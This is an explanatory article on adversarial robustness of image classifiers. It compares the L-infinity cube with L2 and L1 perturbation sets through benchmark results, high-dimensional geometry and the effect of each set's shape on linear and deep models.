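# Is the L-infinity cube the right perturbation set for testing the adversarial robustness of image classifiers?

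## Adversarial perturbations and what would make a perturbation set right

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In image classification, the change can be too small for a person to see and still move the model's answer from "horse" to "deer". To measure how well a model withstands such changes, researchers fix in advance the set of changes an attacker may make, called the perturbation set, and search it for one that causes an error. Most tests let the attacker alter every colour value in the image by up to a fixed small amount, called the budget. These changes form a cube, which is the unit ball of the L-infinity (or Chebyshev) distance scaled by the budget. The cube is easy to describe and search, but researchers disagree about how much one can conclude about a model from a good score on it.

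### Images, norms and budgets

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a vector $x$ with $d = 32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ entries, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Image files usually store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. One step of the stored scale, called a grey level, then equals 1/255, or about 0.004.

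A classifier $g$ turns the vector into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose it correctly assigns $x$ to class $c$. An adversarial example is an altered image $x + \delta$ that $g$ assigns to some other class, even though the change $\delta$ stays within the budget $\varepsilon$ and the result is still a legal image. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give a definition that amounts to this:

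$$\arg\max_k\, g_k(x+\delta) \neq c, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that measures the overall size of a list of changes as a single number. Most papers use one of three norms. The table applies each to an image with only two values, where the attacker raises one value by 0.03 and lowers the other by 0.04.

| Norm | Formula | Size of (0.03, −0.04) | Shape of the perturbation set |
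|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $\sum_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | 0.07 | diamond; cross-polytope in higher dimensions |
| L2 | $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$ | 0.05 | disc; ball in higher dimensions |
| L-infinity | $\max_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | 0.04 | square; cube in higher dimensions |

With a budget of 0.05, this change lies inside the square, on the edge of the disc and outside the diamond. The change (0.05, 0) belongs to all three sets, but (0.05, 0.05) belongs only to the square. L-infinity limits only the size of the largest single change, so the attacker can make every other change just as large without using more of the budget. Under L1, every change uses up part of the budget.

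The perturbation set is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In the usual academic test, the attacker wants any wrong answer and has full knowledge of the model, including its weights (the white-box setting). *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) holds the attacker's goal and knowledge constant and defines the threat model by the perturbation set alone. This practice is common, which is why arguments about threat models are often arguments about norms.

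Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every change in the set. Computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that for norm balls the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers therefore run attacks and report the share of images still classified correctly under the strongest attack they found. This figure is an upper bound, since a better attack can only lower it. Proofs give lower bounds, but these are often far below the true value. A published robust accuracy therefore depends on the quality of the attacks as well as on the model and the set.

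### How the cube became the standard

Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to adversarial examples in 2013, using a computationally intensive optimisation procedure to find them. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made the case for the cube, starting from the precision of sensors. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of its range. If every entry of a perturbation is smaller than that, the camera or the file could not have recorded the difference, so a classifier should give the same answer.

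This reasoning leads to L-infinity in particular, because precision limits each value separately. An L2 budget of one grey level would stop an attacker from shifting all 3,072 values by half a grey level at once, even though an 8-bit file cannot store a change that small in any value.

This argument, however, covers only changes smaller than one grey level, and Goodfellow and colleagues used much larger changes in some of their experiments. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used a budget of 0.007, which matched the smallest stored step once the network under attack had converted the image to its own number range. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used 0.25, or about 64 grey levels. They defended the larger budget by arguing that MNIST pixels mean roughly "ink" or "no ink" and that people can easily read digits with changes of that size.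 The paper that introduced the cube therefore contained two justifications for it, one based on what a sensor can record and one based on what a person can still read, and only the second can support the budgets that later became standard.

The same paper introduced the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs only one gradient computation per image. It moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the model's loss, a numerical measure of its error. This rule follows from the geometry of the cube. With a budget of 0.25, the attack raised one network's error rate on MNIST to 89.4%. Because the attack was so fast, Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new adversarial examples at every step of training and mix them with the clean ones. This method, called adversarial training, reduced the error rate on attacked digits to 17.9%. The attack's speed probably contributed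 as much to the cube's later use as the argument about sensors did.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula. Write $\mathcal{S}$ for the perturbation set, $L$ for the loss and $\theta$ for the model's adjustable parameters. The trainer's problem is then

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

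The part of the formula inside the brackets describes an attacker looking for the allowed change to an image $x$ with label $y$ that causes the highest loss. The part outside the brackets describes a trainer looking for parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average. The formula works for any set $\mathcal{S}$, and a low enough value amounts to a guarantee against every change in that set, but implies nothing about changes outside it.

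For the attacker's half they used projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the cube, then repeatedly moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss and brings any value that exceeds the budget back to the limit. On CIFAR-10 they trained with seven steps of two grey levels each and a budget of eight. The trained network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. With the network and perturbation set unchanged, its accuracy fell as the search improved, from 56.1% against the one-step sign attack to 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

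Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would push the figure much lower. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This evidence concerns how well one can search the cube, but they wrote little about the choice of the cube itself. They said that the set should capture perceptual similarity, called the L-infinity ball a natural notion that others had recently studied, and described richer notions of similarity as an important direction for future research. They reported no experiment with human observers to justify the choice of eight grey levels.

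In the years that followed, many groups published defences that later attacks broke. Croce and Hein attributed part of the problem to the way people commonly ran PGD, with a fixed step size and the standard cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant doesn't change its predictions, but it can shrink the gradient of that loss until the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so a vulnerable model looks robust.

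Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that stays the same when the model's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries to the model. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

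RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues launched in the same year, made AutoAttack its standard test and fixed the perturbation budgets. The L-infinity budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 on ImageNet. There is also an L2 ranking for the CIFAR datasets, with a budget of 0.5. The organisers took these budgets from earlier papers, on the understanding that no perturbation in the set should change the true label. They exclude models with zero gradients, models that behave randomly and models that solve an optimisation problem for each prediction, because standard attacks give poor estimates of their robustness. If an adaptive attack, one designed for a particular defence, does more damage than AutoAttack, the leaderboard also reports the lower accuracy.

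Two papers from 2026 still follow this convention. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), a June paper on a new add-on defence, uses 8/255 by default and describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. In November, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) used the same budget and attacks to assess a form of adversarial training that needs less compute, which reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10 with a small network.

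### Current scores at the standard budgets

According to RobustBench, a network trained without adversarial examples scores 94.78% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% under attack at 8/255. The entry from Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% under attack. In April 2026 the top entry was still the model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which was trained with 300 million synthetic images and scored 73.71%. The runner-up, a 2024 modification of that model called MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack cut this to 73.10%.

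*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) has since surpassed the 73.71% figure, reporting 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. What happened to MeanSparse is a reason for some caution about any margin this small. Still, Wu and colleagues used a standard network design with no special defensive component, so an adaptive attack has less to exploit.

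On ImageNet the leaderboard lags further behind. In July, Bunzel (2026) recorded in *VanillaBench* that the leaderboard's best entry had a robust accuracy of 62.12% at 4/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already reported 71.0% on the 5,000 test images that RobustBench uses, for a model with a billion parameters adversarially trained on about a billion images. Bunzel found no model newer than 2024 among the 98 CIFAR-10 and 30 ImageNet models in the L-infinity rankings.

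These gains come with lower accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared the leaderboard's models with conventionally trained networks of the same or a closely related design. The robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is approximate because many of the comparisons used a related design when nobody had published a figure for the exact one. An organisation that deploys an adversarially trained model therefore accepts more everyday mistakes in exchange for protection against the changes in the perturbation set, which is a bad trade if those are the wrong changes.

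### Four tests of a perturbation set

"Right" can mean several things here, and much of the disagreement about the cube comes from people who have different ones in mind.

The oldest expectation of a perturbation set is that its changes go unnoticed. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated their attack with a perturbation too small to see, and Bartoldson and colleagues still describe the problem as one of imperceptible perturbations. People who can't notice a change have no reason to check the model's answer. Experiments with observers are needed to determine whether the cube meets this expectation at eight grey levels, or at four. The answer may well vary from image to image, because the cube limits how much each value changes but not the pattern of the changes.

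A second requirement is that the allowed changes keep the true label, because robust accuracy counts every changed prediction as a mistake. If a change turns a picture of a horse into what people would call a deer, a model that answers "deer" is marked wrong even though it is right. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who may move each value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle, from which no classifier can recover the label. The cube must therefore stop preserving labels at some budget below this. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people no longer recognise the original class in about a tenth of the attacked CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

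A perturbation can be visible without changing the correct label. The MNIST digits at a budget of 0.25, for example, are visibly altered but perfectly legible. Someone who cares only about correct labels will therefore accept a much larger perturbation set than someone who cares about concealment.

Another test of a perturbation set is whether it matches the changes real attackers would make. Someone who uploads a file controls every stored value and could in principle make any change in the cube. Someone who sticks tape on a road sign controls only a patch of the scene. They cannot set individual pixels and have no reason to keep the change to any pixel small. A set can fail this test by including changes no attacker would bother to make or by leaving out changes attackers do make. Omissions are easy to miss if one checks only whether the changes in the set are subtle and leave the correct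 label unchanged.

Finally, a benchmark needs a perturbation set that is tractable and comparable across papers. The cube meets both requirements well. PGD can project back onto it by clipping each value separately, a single number describes it, and dozens of groups have published results at the same budget. But the L2 ball is about as tractable, since Croce and Hein note that projection onto either set has a simple exact formula. Comparability comes largely from convention, so it is a good reason to keep an existing standard but only weak evidence that the standard was well chosen.

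The tests conflict. A smaller budget makes perturbations more likely to go unnoticed and preserve labels, but it also excludes more of what an attacker might do. A set that closely followed human judgement would be harder to search for adversarial examples, and without a reliable search, the robust accuracies measured on it would be hard to trust.

### The answers on offer

Croce and colleagues keep the cube as a common benchmark, alongside a smaller L2 ranking. They call robustness to small norm-bounded changes "a necessary but not sufficient notion of robustness". On this view, a model that fails inside the cube has a fault, whatever else it can withstand. They add that work on norm-bounded robustness has proved useful outside security, such as in transfer learning and in making models easier to interpret. Most people who publish results at 8/255 take this position in practice, whether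 or not they argue for it.

Others would test several norms together, so that a model cannot score well by resisting only one. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated testing tool, reports a worst-case gap between norms that averages 23.5 percentage points over ten models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Wang and colleagues also report L1 and L2 results alongside L-infinity. They trained their largest model only against L-infinity attacks, but it beat the best earlier L-infinity-trained models by about 13 points under L1 attacks and 14 under L2. Protection against one norm evidently carries over to others to some degree, and whether testing a second and third norm is worth the extra computation depends on how much.

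A more radical proposal is to replace the norms with sets built from perception or from data. Mądry and colleagues allowed for such sets in 2017. By 2020 Croce and colleagues could list several candidates: small geometric distortions, shifts of colour, changes limited by Wasserstein distance (roughly, how much brightness has to move within the image, and how far), and changes to a neural network's internal description of the image. Bartoldson and colleagues partly support this proposal. They don't specify a new set, but they insist that attacks should produce only images that still fit their original label.

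Justin Gilmer and colleagues, whose critique comes from computer security, would derive the perturbation set from a concrete attacker. They would first establish what the attacker wants and can alter, then write down the changes that follow. The set for someone who uploads files to a content filter would look quite different from the set for someone who tampers with road signs, and neither would need to resemble a cube.

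## The cube, the cross-polytope and the ball in many dimensions

For an image with only two colour values, the three perturbation sets of radius ε look much alike. The L-infinity set is a square with sides of length 2ε. The L1 set is a diamond whose four corners touch the midpoints of the square's sides. It is the same square turned by 45 degrees and shrunk by a factor of √2, so it has half the area. The L2 disc lies between the two and fills 79% of the square. In two dimensions, then, the L1 and L-infinity sets differ only in size and angle, and a good score on one should mean roughly the same as a good score on the other.

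### Corners, faces and containment

The resemblance ends in three dimensions. With three colour values, the L-infinity set is an ordinary cube, with 8 corners and 6 faces, and the L1 set is an octahedron, with 6 corners and 8 faces, so rotating and scaling one can't produce the other. In $d$ dimensions the cube has $2^d$ corners and $2d$ faces, while the cross-polytope has $2d$ corners and $2^d$ faces. For CIFAR-10, $d = 3{,}072$, so $2d$ is 6,144 and $2^d$ is about $10^{925}$.

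At a corner of the cube, the attacker has moved every colour value by the full budget, some up and some down. The cube has so many corners because the attacker can choose the direction separately for each value. The fast gradient sign method reaches one of them in a single step. At a corner of the cross-polytope, the attacker has used the whole budget on one colour value and left the other 3,071 unchanged.

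Two chains of inequalities relate the three norms in any number of dimensions:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \lVert\delta\rVert_1, \qquad\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_1 \le \sqrt d\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le d\,\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty .$$

The chain on the left shows that, at equal radius, the cross-polytope lies inside the ball and the ball lies inside the cube. A change with an L1 size of at most ε also has an L2 size of at most ε, and a change with an L2 size of at most ε can't move any single value by more than ε. The chain on the right gives the smallest radius at which each of the other two sets contains the cube, which is $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ for the ball and $\varepsilon d$ for the cross-polytope.

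A change to a single value has the same size under all three norms, but an equal change to every value makes the norms differ as much as possible. At the centre of one of the cube's faces, one value has changed by ε and the rest are unchanged, so the Euclidean distance from the original image is ε. At a corner, every value has changed by ε, and the distance is $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. The corners of a square are 1.41 times as far from its centre as the midpoints of its sides, but the corners of the CIFAR-10 cube are 55 times as far out as the face centres.

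| Dimensions | Corners of the cube | Corners of the cross-polytope | Corner distance ÷ face distance in the cube | Share of the cube inside the ball of equal radius | Share inside the cross-polytope of equal radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.41 | 79% | 50% |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 1.73 | 52% | 17% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 3.16 | 0.25% | 0.00003% |
| 3,072 | about $10^{925}$ | 6,144 | 55.4 | about $10^{-4390}$ | about $10^{-9381}$ |

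### Where the cube's volume lies

The last two columns follow from a formula that mathematicians have had since Dirichlet. Prochno, Thäle and Turchi (2018), in *Geometry of $\ell_p^n$-balls*, a survey of these shapes, give the volume of the unit ball of any $p$-norm. With radius $r$ it reads

$$\mathrm{vol} = \frac{\bigl(2r\,\Gamma(1+1/p)\bigr)^d}{\Gamma(1+d/p)},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For the cube, $1/p$ counts as zero and the volume is simply $(2r)^d$. Dividing the ball's volume by the cube's gives the share of the cube that the inscribed ball fills:

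$$\frac{(\sqrt{\pi}/2)^d}{\Gamma(1+d/2)} .$$

For CIFAR-10 the numerator is about $10^{-161.1}$ and the denominator, the factorial of 1,536, is about $10^{4229.2}$. The ball therefore fills about $10^{-4390}$ of the cube, even though it touches the centre of every face.

One can see why by picking a change at random from the cube. Each value then moves by a random amount between −ε and ε, and the square of that amount averages $\varepsilon^2/3$. Over $d$ values the squares add up to about $d\varepsilon^2/3$, so the Euclidean length of the change is close to

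$$\varepsilon\sqrt{d/3}.$$

A change lies in the inscribed ball only if the squares of its values sum to at most $\varepsilon^2$. When a change is drawn uniformly from the cube, each squared value averages $\varepsilon^2/3$, so the expected sum reaches that limit after three values, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

At the standard budget of 8/255, a random point of the cube has an L2 length of about 1.00. The standard deviation is about 0.8% of the average, according to a central limit theorem in the survey by Prochno and colleagues, so a ball of radius 0.98 would contain less than 1% of the cube's volume and a ball of radius 1.03 more than 99%. A random change within the cube is therefore almost always about twice as long as the usual L2 budget of 0.5 allows. A corner has an L2 length of 1.74 and an L1 length of 96.

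Attackers don't choose perturbations at random, and the ones they find lie even farther from the center of the cube than random ones. Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020), in *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, measured the perturbations that PGD produced on CIFAR-10 when no value could change by more than about 0.031. The perturbations' average L2 length was 1.40 on an ordinary network and 1.64 on one trained to resist L2 attacks. The corners of that cube are about 1.72 from its center, so PGD tends to change most values by the maximum or close to it.

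### The usual budgets on CIFAR-10

Researchers give the three sets very different radii. Many use 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), for instance, describes training on CIFAR-10 with these L-infinity and L1 budgets. The table compares what the three budgets permit.

| Perturbation set | Largest change to one colour value | Largest equal change to all 3,072 values | L2 distance from the centre to the surface |
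|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, 8/255 | 0.031 (8 grey levels) | 0.031 (8 grey levels) | 0.031 to 1.74 |
| L2 ball, 0.5 | 0.5 (about 128 grey levels) | 0.0090 (2.3 grey levels) | 0.5 everywhere |
| Cross-polytope, 12 | 12 by the norm alone; 1 (255 grey levels) in a legal image | 0.0039 (1.0 grey level) | 0.22 to 12 |

With the L1 budget, an attacker could change twelve values from black to white or shift every value by one grey level. Within the cube, an attacker can shift every value by eight grey levels, but none by more.

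None of these three sets contains another. Raising every value by 8 grey levels stays inside only the cube, and raising a single value by 0.9 stays inside only the cross-polytope. Raising every value by 2 grey levels stays inside the cube and the ball, but the change has an L1 size of 24, twice the L1 budget. Raising one value by 0.4 stays inside the ball and the cross-polytope, but the change is about thirteen times the cube's limit.

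Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p \geq 1$*, state the general condition. For two norms with $p < q$, neither set contains the other when

$$\varepsilon_q < \varepsilon_p < d^{\,1/p-1/q}\,\varepsilon_q .$$

For an L-infinity budget of 8/255, this means an L2 budget between 0.031 and 1.74 and an L1 budget between 0.031 and 96. The usual L2 and L1 budgets lie well within these ranges.

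In at least one published combination of budgets, one perturbation set contains another. *S2O* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, reports union accuracy, the share of test images that survive attacks from every one of several perturbation sets. It uses two combinations of L-infinity, L2 and L1 budgets, (2/255, 0.5, 12) and (8/255, 1.5, 12). No set contains another in the second combination, but in the first, the corners of the cube have an L2 length of only 0.43. The entire cube therefore lies inside the L2 ball, and the three sets together cover no more than the L2 and L1 balls do. A model that withstands every change in the L2 ball also withstands every change in the cube, so the L-infinity test can lower the union accuracy only by catching errors that the L2 attack was too weak to find.

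### Matching the radii

If one perturbation set contains another, the larger set gives a test at least as strict, because it includes every attack in the smaller one. At equal radius the cube contains both the ball and the cross-polytope, so it is always the strictest of the three. But an L2 radius of 8/255 would be nearly useless, since an attacker who spread the change evenly could move each value by only about a seventh of a grey level, which an 8-bit file cannot store. When the radii differ and neither of two sets contains the other, a model's robust accuracy can be lower under either norm, and changing one radius can reverse the order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats the norm and the radius as joint parts of a robustness specification.

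Comparing norms fairly requires a rule for matching their radii. For the cube of radius 8/255, the matching L2 and L1 radii each vary widely from rule to rule.

| Rule | L2 budget | L1 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Same radius | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Same volume | 0.84 | 35.5 |
| Size of a random point in the cube | 1.00 | 48 |
| Reach (just large enough to cover the cube) | 1.74 | 96 |
| Usual practice | 0.5 | 12 |

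Matching by reach has an obvious flaw. The cube lies wholly inside the ball and makes up a vanishing fraction of it, so it is bound to contain fewer troublesome images. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) raised this objection in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, in response to an argument Goodfellow made for the cube in a lecture that year. Goodfellow had considered an L2 ball of radius 3.96 around an MNIST digit, large enough to contain both a natural 3 and a natural 7. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so dividing 3.96 by $\sqrt{784}$ gives an L-infinity budget of about 0.14. The cube of that size ruled out the earlier attempts to change the digit's class, and Goodfellow concluded that L-infinity was the better norm. Fawzi and colleagues added that comparing the two sets at equal radius would be just as unfair to the cube.

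They proposed matching by volume instead. In high dimensions, the ball with the same volume as a cube has about 0.48 times the radius of the smallest ball that contains the cube. In the example with the 3 and the 7, this raises the cube's budget from 0.14 to about 0.3. Fawzi and colleagues thought the cube might well exclude class changes even at this larger budget, and was probably the better choice for MNIST, where nearly every pixel is either black or white. But they also built a toy problem with the opposite result. Its pictures include a basketball, a football and an umbrella, drawn so faintly that any two of them differ by less than 0.11 at every pixel. A cube of 0.11 around the basketball therefore contains the other two pictures, while the L2 ball of equal volume excludes them. They concluded that the right norm depends on the application.

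Others have used the volume rule to set budgets. Araujo and colleagues paired an L-infinity budget of 0.03 with an L2 budget of 0.8 on CIFAR-10. Wong, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, used the approximation $\varepsilon_2 = \varepsilon_\infty\sqrt{d/\pi}$, which they acknowledge is somewhat too generous. For a CIFAR-10 cube of 2/255 they give a matching L2 budget of 36/255, but the formula gives that number only if $d$ is 1,024, the number of pixels. With all 3,072 colour values it gives about 62.5/255, and the exact volume formula gives about 54/255. Their L2 results on CIFAR-10 therefore apply to a considerably smaller set than their rule calls for.

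Volume is very sensitive to radius in so many dimensions. Increasing the radius of any of these sets by 1% multiplies its volume by about $2 \times 10^{13}$. The inscribed ball has about $10^{-4390}$ of the cube's volume, but would have the same volume as the cube if its radius were 27 times as large.

Araujo and colleagues prove that even when a cube and a ball have equal volume, the fraction of it they share tends to zero as the number of dimensions grows. The inequality in their proof puts that fraction below about $10^{-13}$ for CIFAR-10. They infer that a defence against one norm is unlikely to help against the other. This inference is shaky because the theorem concerns changes spread evenly through the sets, and real attacks are not spread evenly. They acknowledge this and also measured real attacks. When L2 attacks of length 0.83 were run on an ordinary network, the largest change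 to any colour value averaged 0.075, more than twice what their cube allowed, so those attacks did tend to fall outside the cube.

Volume can be a poor guide to whether attacks within two perturbation sets will find the same adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein (2019) used an L1 radius of 2 and an L-infinity radius of 2/255. At these radii, about 98% of the cross-polytope's volume lies inside the cube, because a random point of the cross-polytope spreads the total change thinly over thousands of values. Yet when they attacked ordinarily trained networks, all the L1 adversarial examples lay in the roughly 2% of the cross-polytope outside the cube, and none of the L-infinity examples lay inside the cross-polytope.

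Croce and Hein chose their budgets by a different rule, setting the L1 budget so that $\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}$ was slightly above the L2 budget they wanted. For a linear classifier, this square root is roughly the L2 robustness that follows from withstanding both the cube and the cross-polytope, because such a classifier also withstands every change in their convex hull. For budgets of 8/255 and 12, the rule gives 0.61, not far from the usual 0.5. In the later *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021), they fine-tuned a deep network with several pairs of L-infinity and L1 budgets, from (16/255, 6) to (4/255, 24), all with the same product. The resulting L2 robustness was similar for all pairs, which is consistent with the rule. However, the rule gives an L2 budget only once the other two are fixed, so it can't determine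 how large a cross-polytope belongs with a given cube.

One can also match radii by how much damage the attacks do. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, recommend comparing ranges of budgets with similar attack strength, since a single pair of values can mislead. They set the lower end of each range by looking for a budget so small that adversarial training against it leaves a model about as accurate as ordinary training does. They warn that strength may grow at different rates for different attacks as the budget rises, so the choice of values within the ranges can still affect the conclusion. This approach measures something relevant to robustness, but the matching radii depend on the model, because a network trained against the cube needs a larger L-infinity budget before it fails as often as one trained ordinarily. The method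 is therefore reasonable for comparing attacks on a fixed set of networks, but awkward for setting a benchmark that should treat every network alike.

Matching by visibility would avoid this dependence, because it would set each budget at the point where people begin to notice the changes. Araujo and colleagues say they chose their budgets of 0.03 and 0.8 empirically, as the largest values that avoid visible changes, and also that these values equalise the volumes. If both are true, the agreement is a coincidence, because volume measures how many changes a set contains, while visibility depends on what each change looks like. It is also hard to set an L2 budget by visibility. The ball of radius 0.5, for example, contains both a shift of two grey levels across the whole image and a jump of more than 100 grey levels in a single colour value. These changes have almost the same L2 length, but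 there is no reason to expect people to notice them equally often.

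## What each shape lets an attacker do and a defender prove

The shape of a perturbation set limits what an attacker may do and determines which models an attack can hurt. We start with linear models because we can work out the best attack on them exactly.

### The best attack on a linear model

Suppose a model multiplies each colour value by a weight, adds up the results, and picks one of two classes depending on whether the total is above or below a threshold. With weights $w$, a change $\delta$ moves the total by

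$$w\cdot\delta=\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i .$$

The cube limits each value separately, so the attacker can change each one without reducing how far the others can move. Moving value $i$ by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign gains $\varepsilon\lvert w_i\rvert$, and doing this for every value gains $\varepsilon\sum_i\lvert w_i\rvert$. The resulting change is the corner of the cube that the fast gradient sign method produces.

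In the L2 ball, a larger change to one value leaves less room to change the others. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $w\cdot\delta\le\lVert w\rVert_2\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, with equality only when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $w$. The best attack therefore changes each value in proportion to its weight, which raises $w\cdot\delta$ to $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$.

In the cross-polytope, each unit of budget used on value $i$ gains the attacker $\lvert w_i\rvert$. The attacker therefore gains the most, $\varepsilon\max_i\lvert w_i\rvert$, by using the whole budget on the value with the largest $\lvert w_i\rvert$.

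One formula covers all three cases:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 .$$

The norm on the right is the dual norm. L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other, and L2 is its own dual.

A model for CIFAR-10 images could put a weight of 0.01 on each of the 3,072 values, or a weight of 0.554 on a single value and zero on the rest. Both weight vectors have the same L2 length. The table gives the largest shift in the total for each at the usual budgets.

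| Perturbation set | 0.01 on every value | 0.554 on one value |
|---|---|---|
| Cube, 8/255 | 0.964 | 0.017 |
| L2 ball, 0.5 | 0.277 | 0.277 |
| Cross-polytope, 12 | 0.120 | 0.554 |

The last entry assumes that the image must stay legal, so the one value that matters can move by at most 1. The norm alone would allow a shift of 6.65. If an image's total clears the threshold by 0.5, only the cube attack can break the evenly weighted model, and only the cross-polytope attack can break the concentrated one. The L2 attack can shift the total by the same amount in both models.

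The cube attack is strong on the even model because thousands of tiny effects all add up in the same direction. A random change from the same cube typically moves the total by only 0.010, since most of its effects cancel, while the corner moves it 96 times as far. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard proved more generally that random noise must be about $\sqrt d$ times as long as the smallest adversarial change that alters a linear classifier's prediction before the noise alters it too.

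### When the cube penalises the right models

Whether a test should penalize evenly spread weights depends on what the weights respond to. It clearly should in an example built by Fawzi and colleagues. Their images contain a single vertical or horizontal line, and every pixel is also brighter by a small amount $a$ in the vertical class and darker by $a$ in the horizontal one. A linear model can classify every image correctly by adding up the pixels and ignoring the line. Shifting every pixel by $a$ brings that model to its threshold. The shift has an L2 size of $a\sqrt d$ but an L-infinity size of only $a$, so even a very small cube exposes the model's reliance on brightness. For two-by-two-pixel images, they compared the linear model with a quadratic model that responds to the line's direction. The smallest L2 change that makes this quadratic model fail is 0.71, and it produces an image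 halfway between a vertical and a horizontal line.

In their faint pictures of a basketball, a football and an umbrella, the weak signal spread across the image is what the classifier has to recognise, whereas in the lines it was a shortcut. The cube lets the attacker erase this signal because the difference at each pixel is small. The L2 ball of equal volume around the basketball picture excludes the other two pictures because they differ from the basketball over a wide area, and a change of 0.11 per pixel leaves that ball once it covers more than about 23% of the pixels.

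A defender who trains against the cube discards such signals in either case. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, worked out the best classifiers for data from two bell-shaped clouds, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. If the classes are equally common, the best ordinary classifier is also the best one against L2 attacks. Against the cube, the best linear classifier soft-thresholds the mean, which gives each value the weight

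$$w_i=\mathrm{sign}(\mu_i)\,\max(\lvert\mu_i\rvert-\varepsilon,\,0).$$

The classifier that best resists attacks within the cube ignores every value whose class averages lie within $\varepsilon$ of their midpoint, because an attacker can push that value across the midpoint. If $\mu_i$ is 0.01 for all 3,072 values, an attacker with a cube of 8/255 can remove all the signal, however many values carry it. An L2 ball of radius 0.5 leaves a little signal, since each class centre is 0.554 from the midpoint.

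### How far this carries to deep networks

Over a small enough distance, a deep network's loss changes almost linearly, and its gradient plays the role that the weights play in a linear model. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, used this approximation to show that an attack of size $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by about $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient. They also trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of regularisation. The average gradient norm predicted almost exactly how often attacks succeeded, whatever the training method. Those attacks moved each pixel value by at most 0.5% of its range, or 1.3 grey levels. The standard budget is about six times larger, and the approximation is more likely to fail at that size, which is why PGD recomputes the gradient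 at every step.

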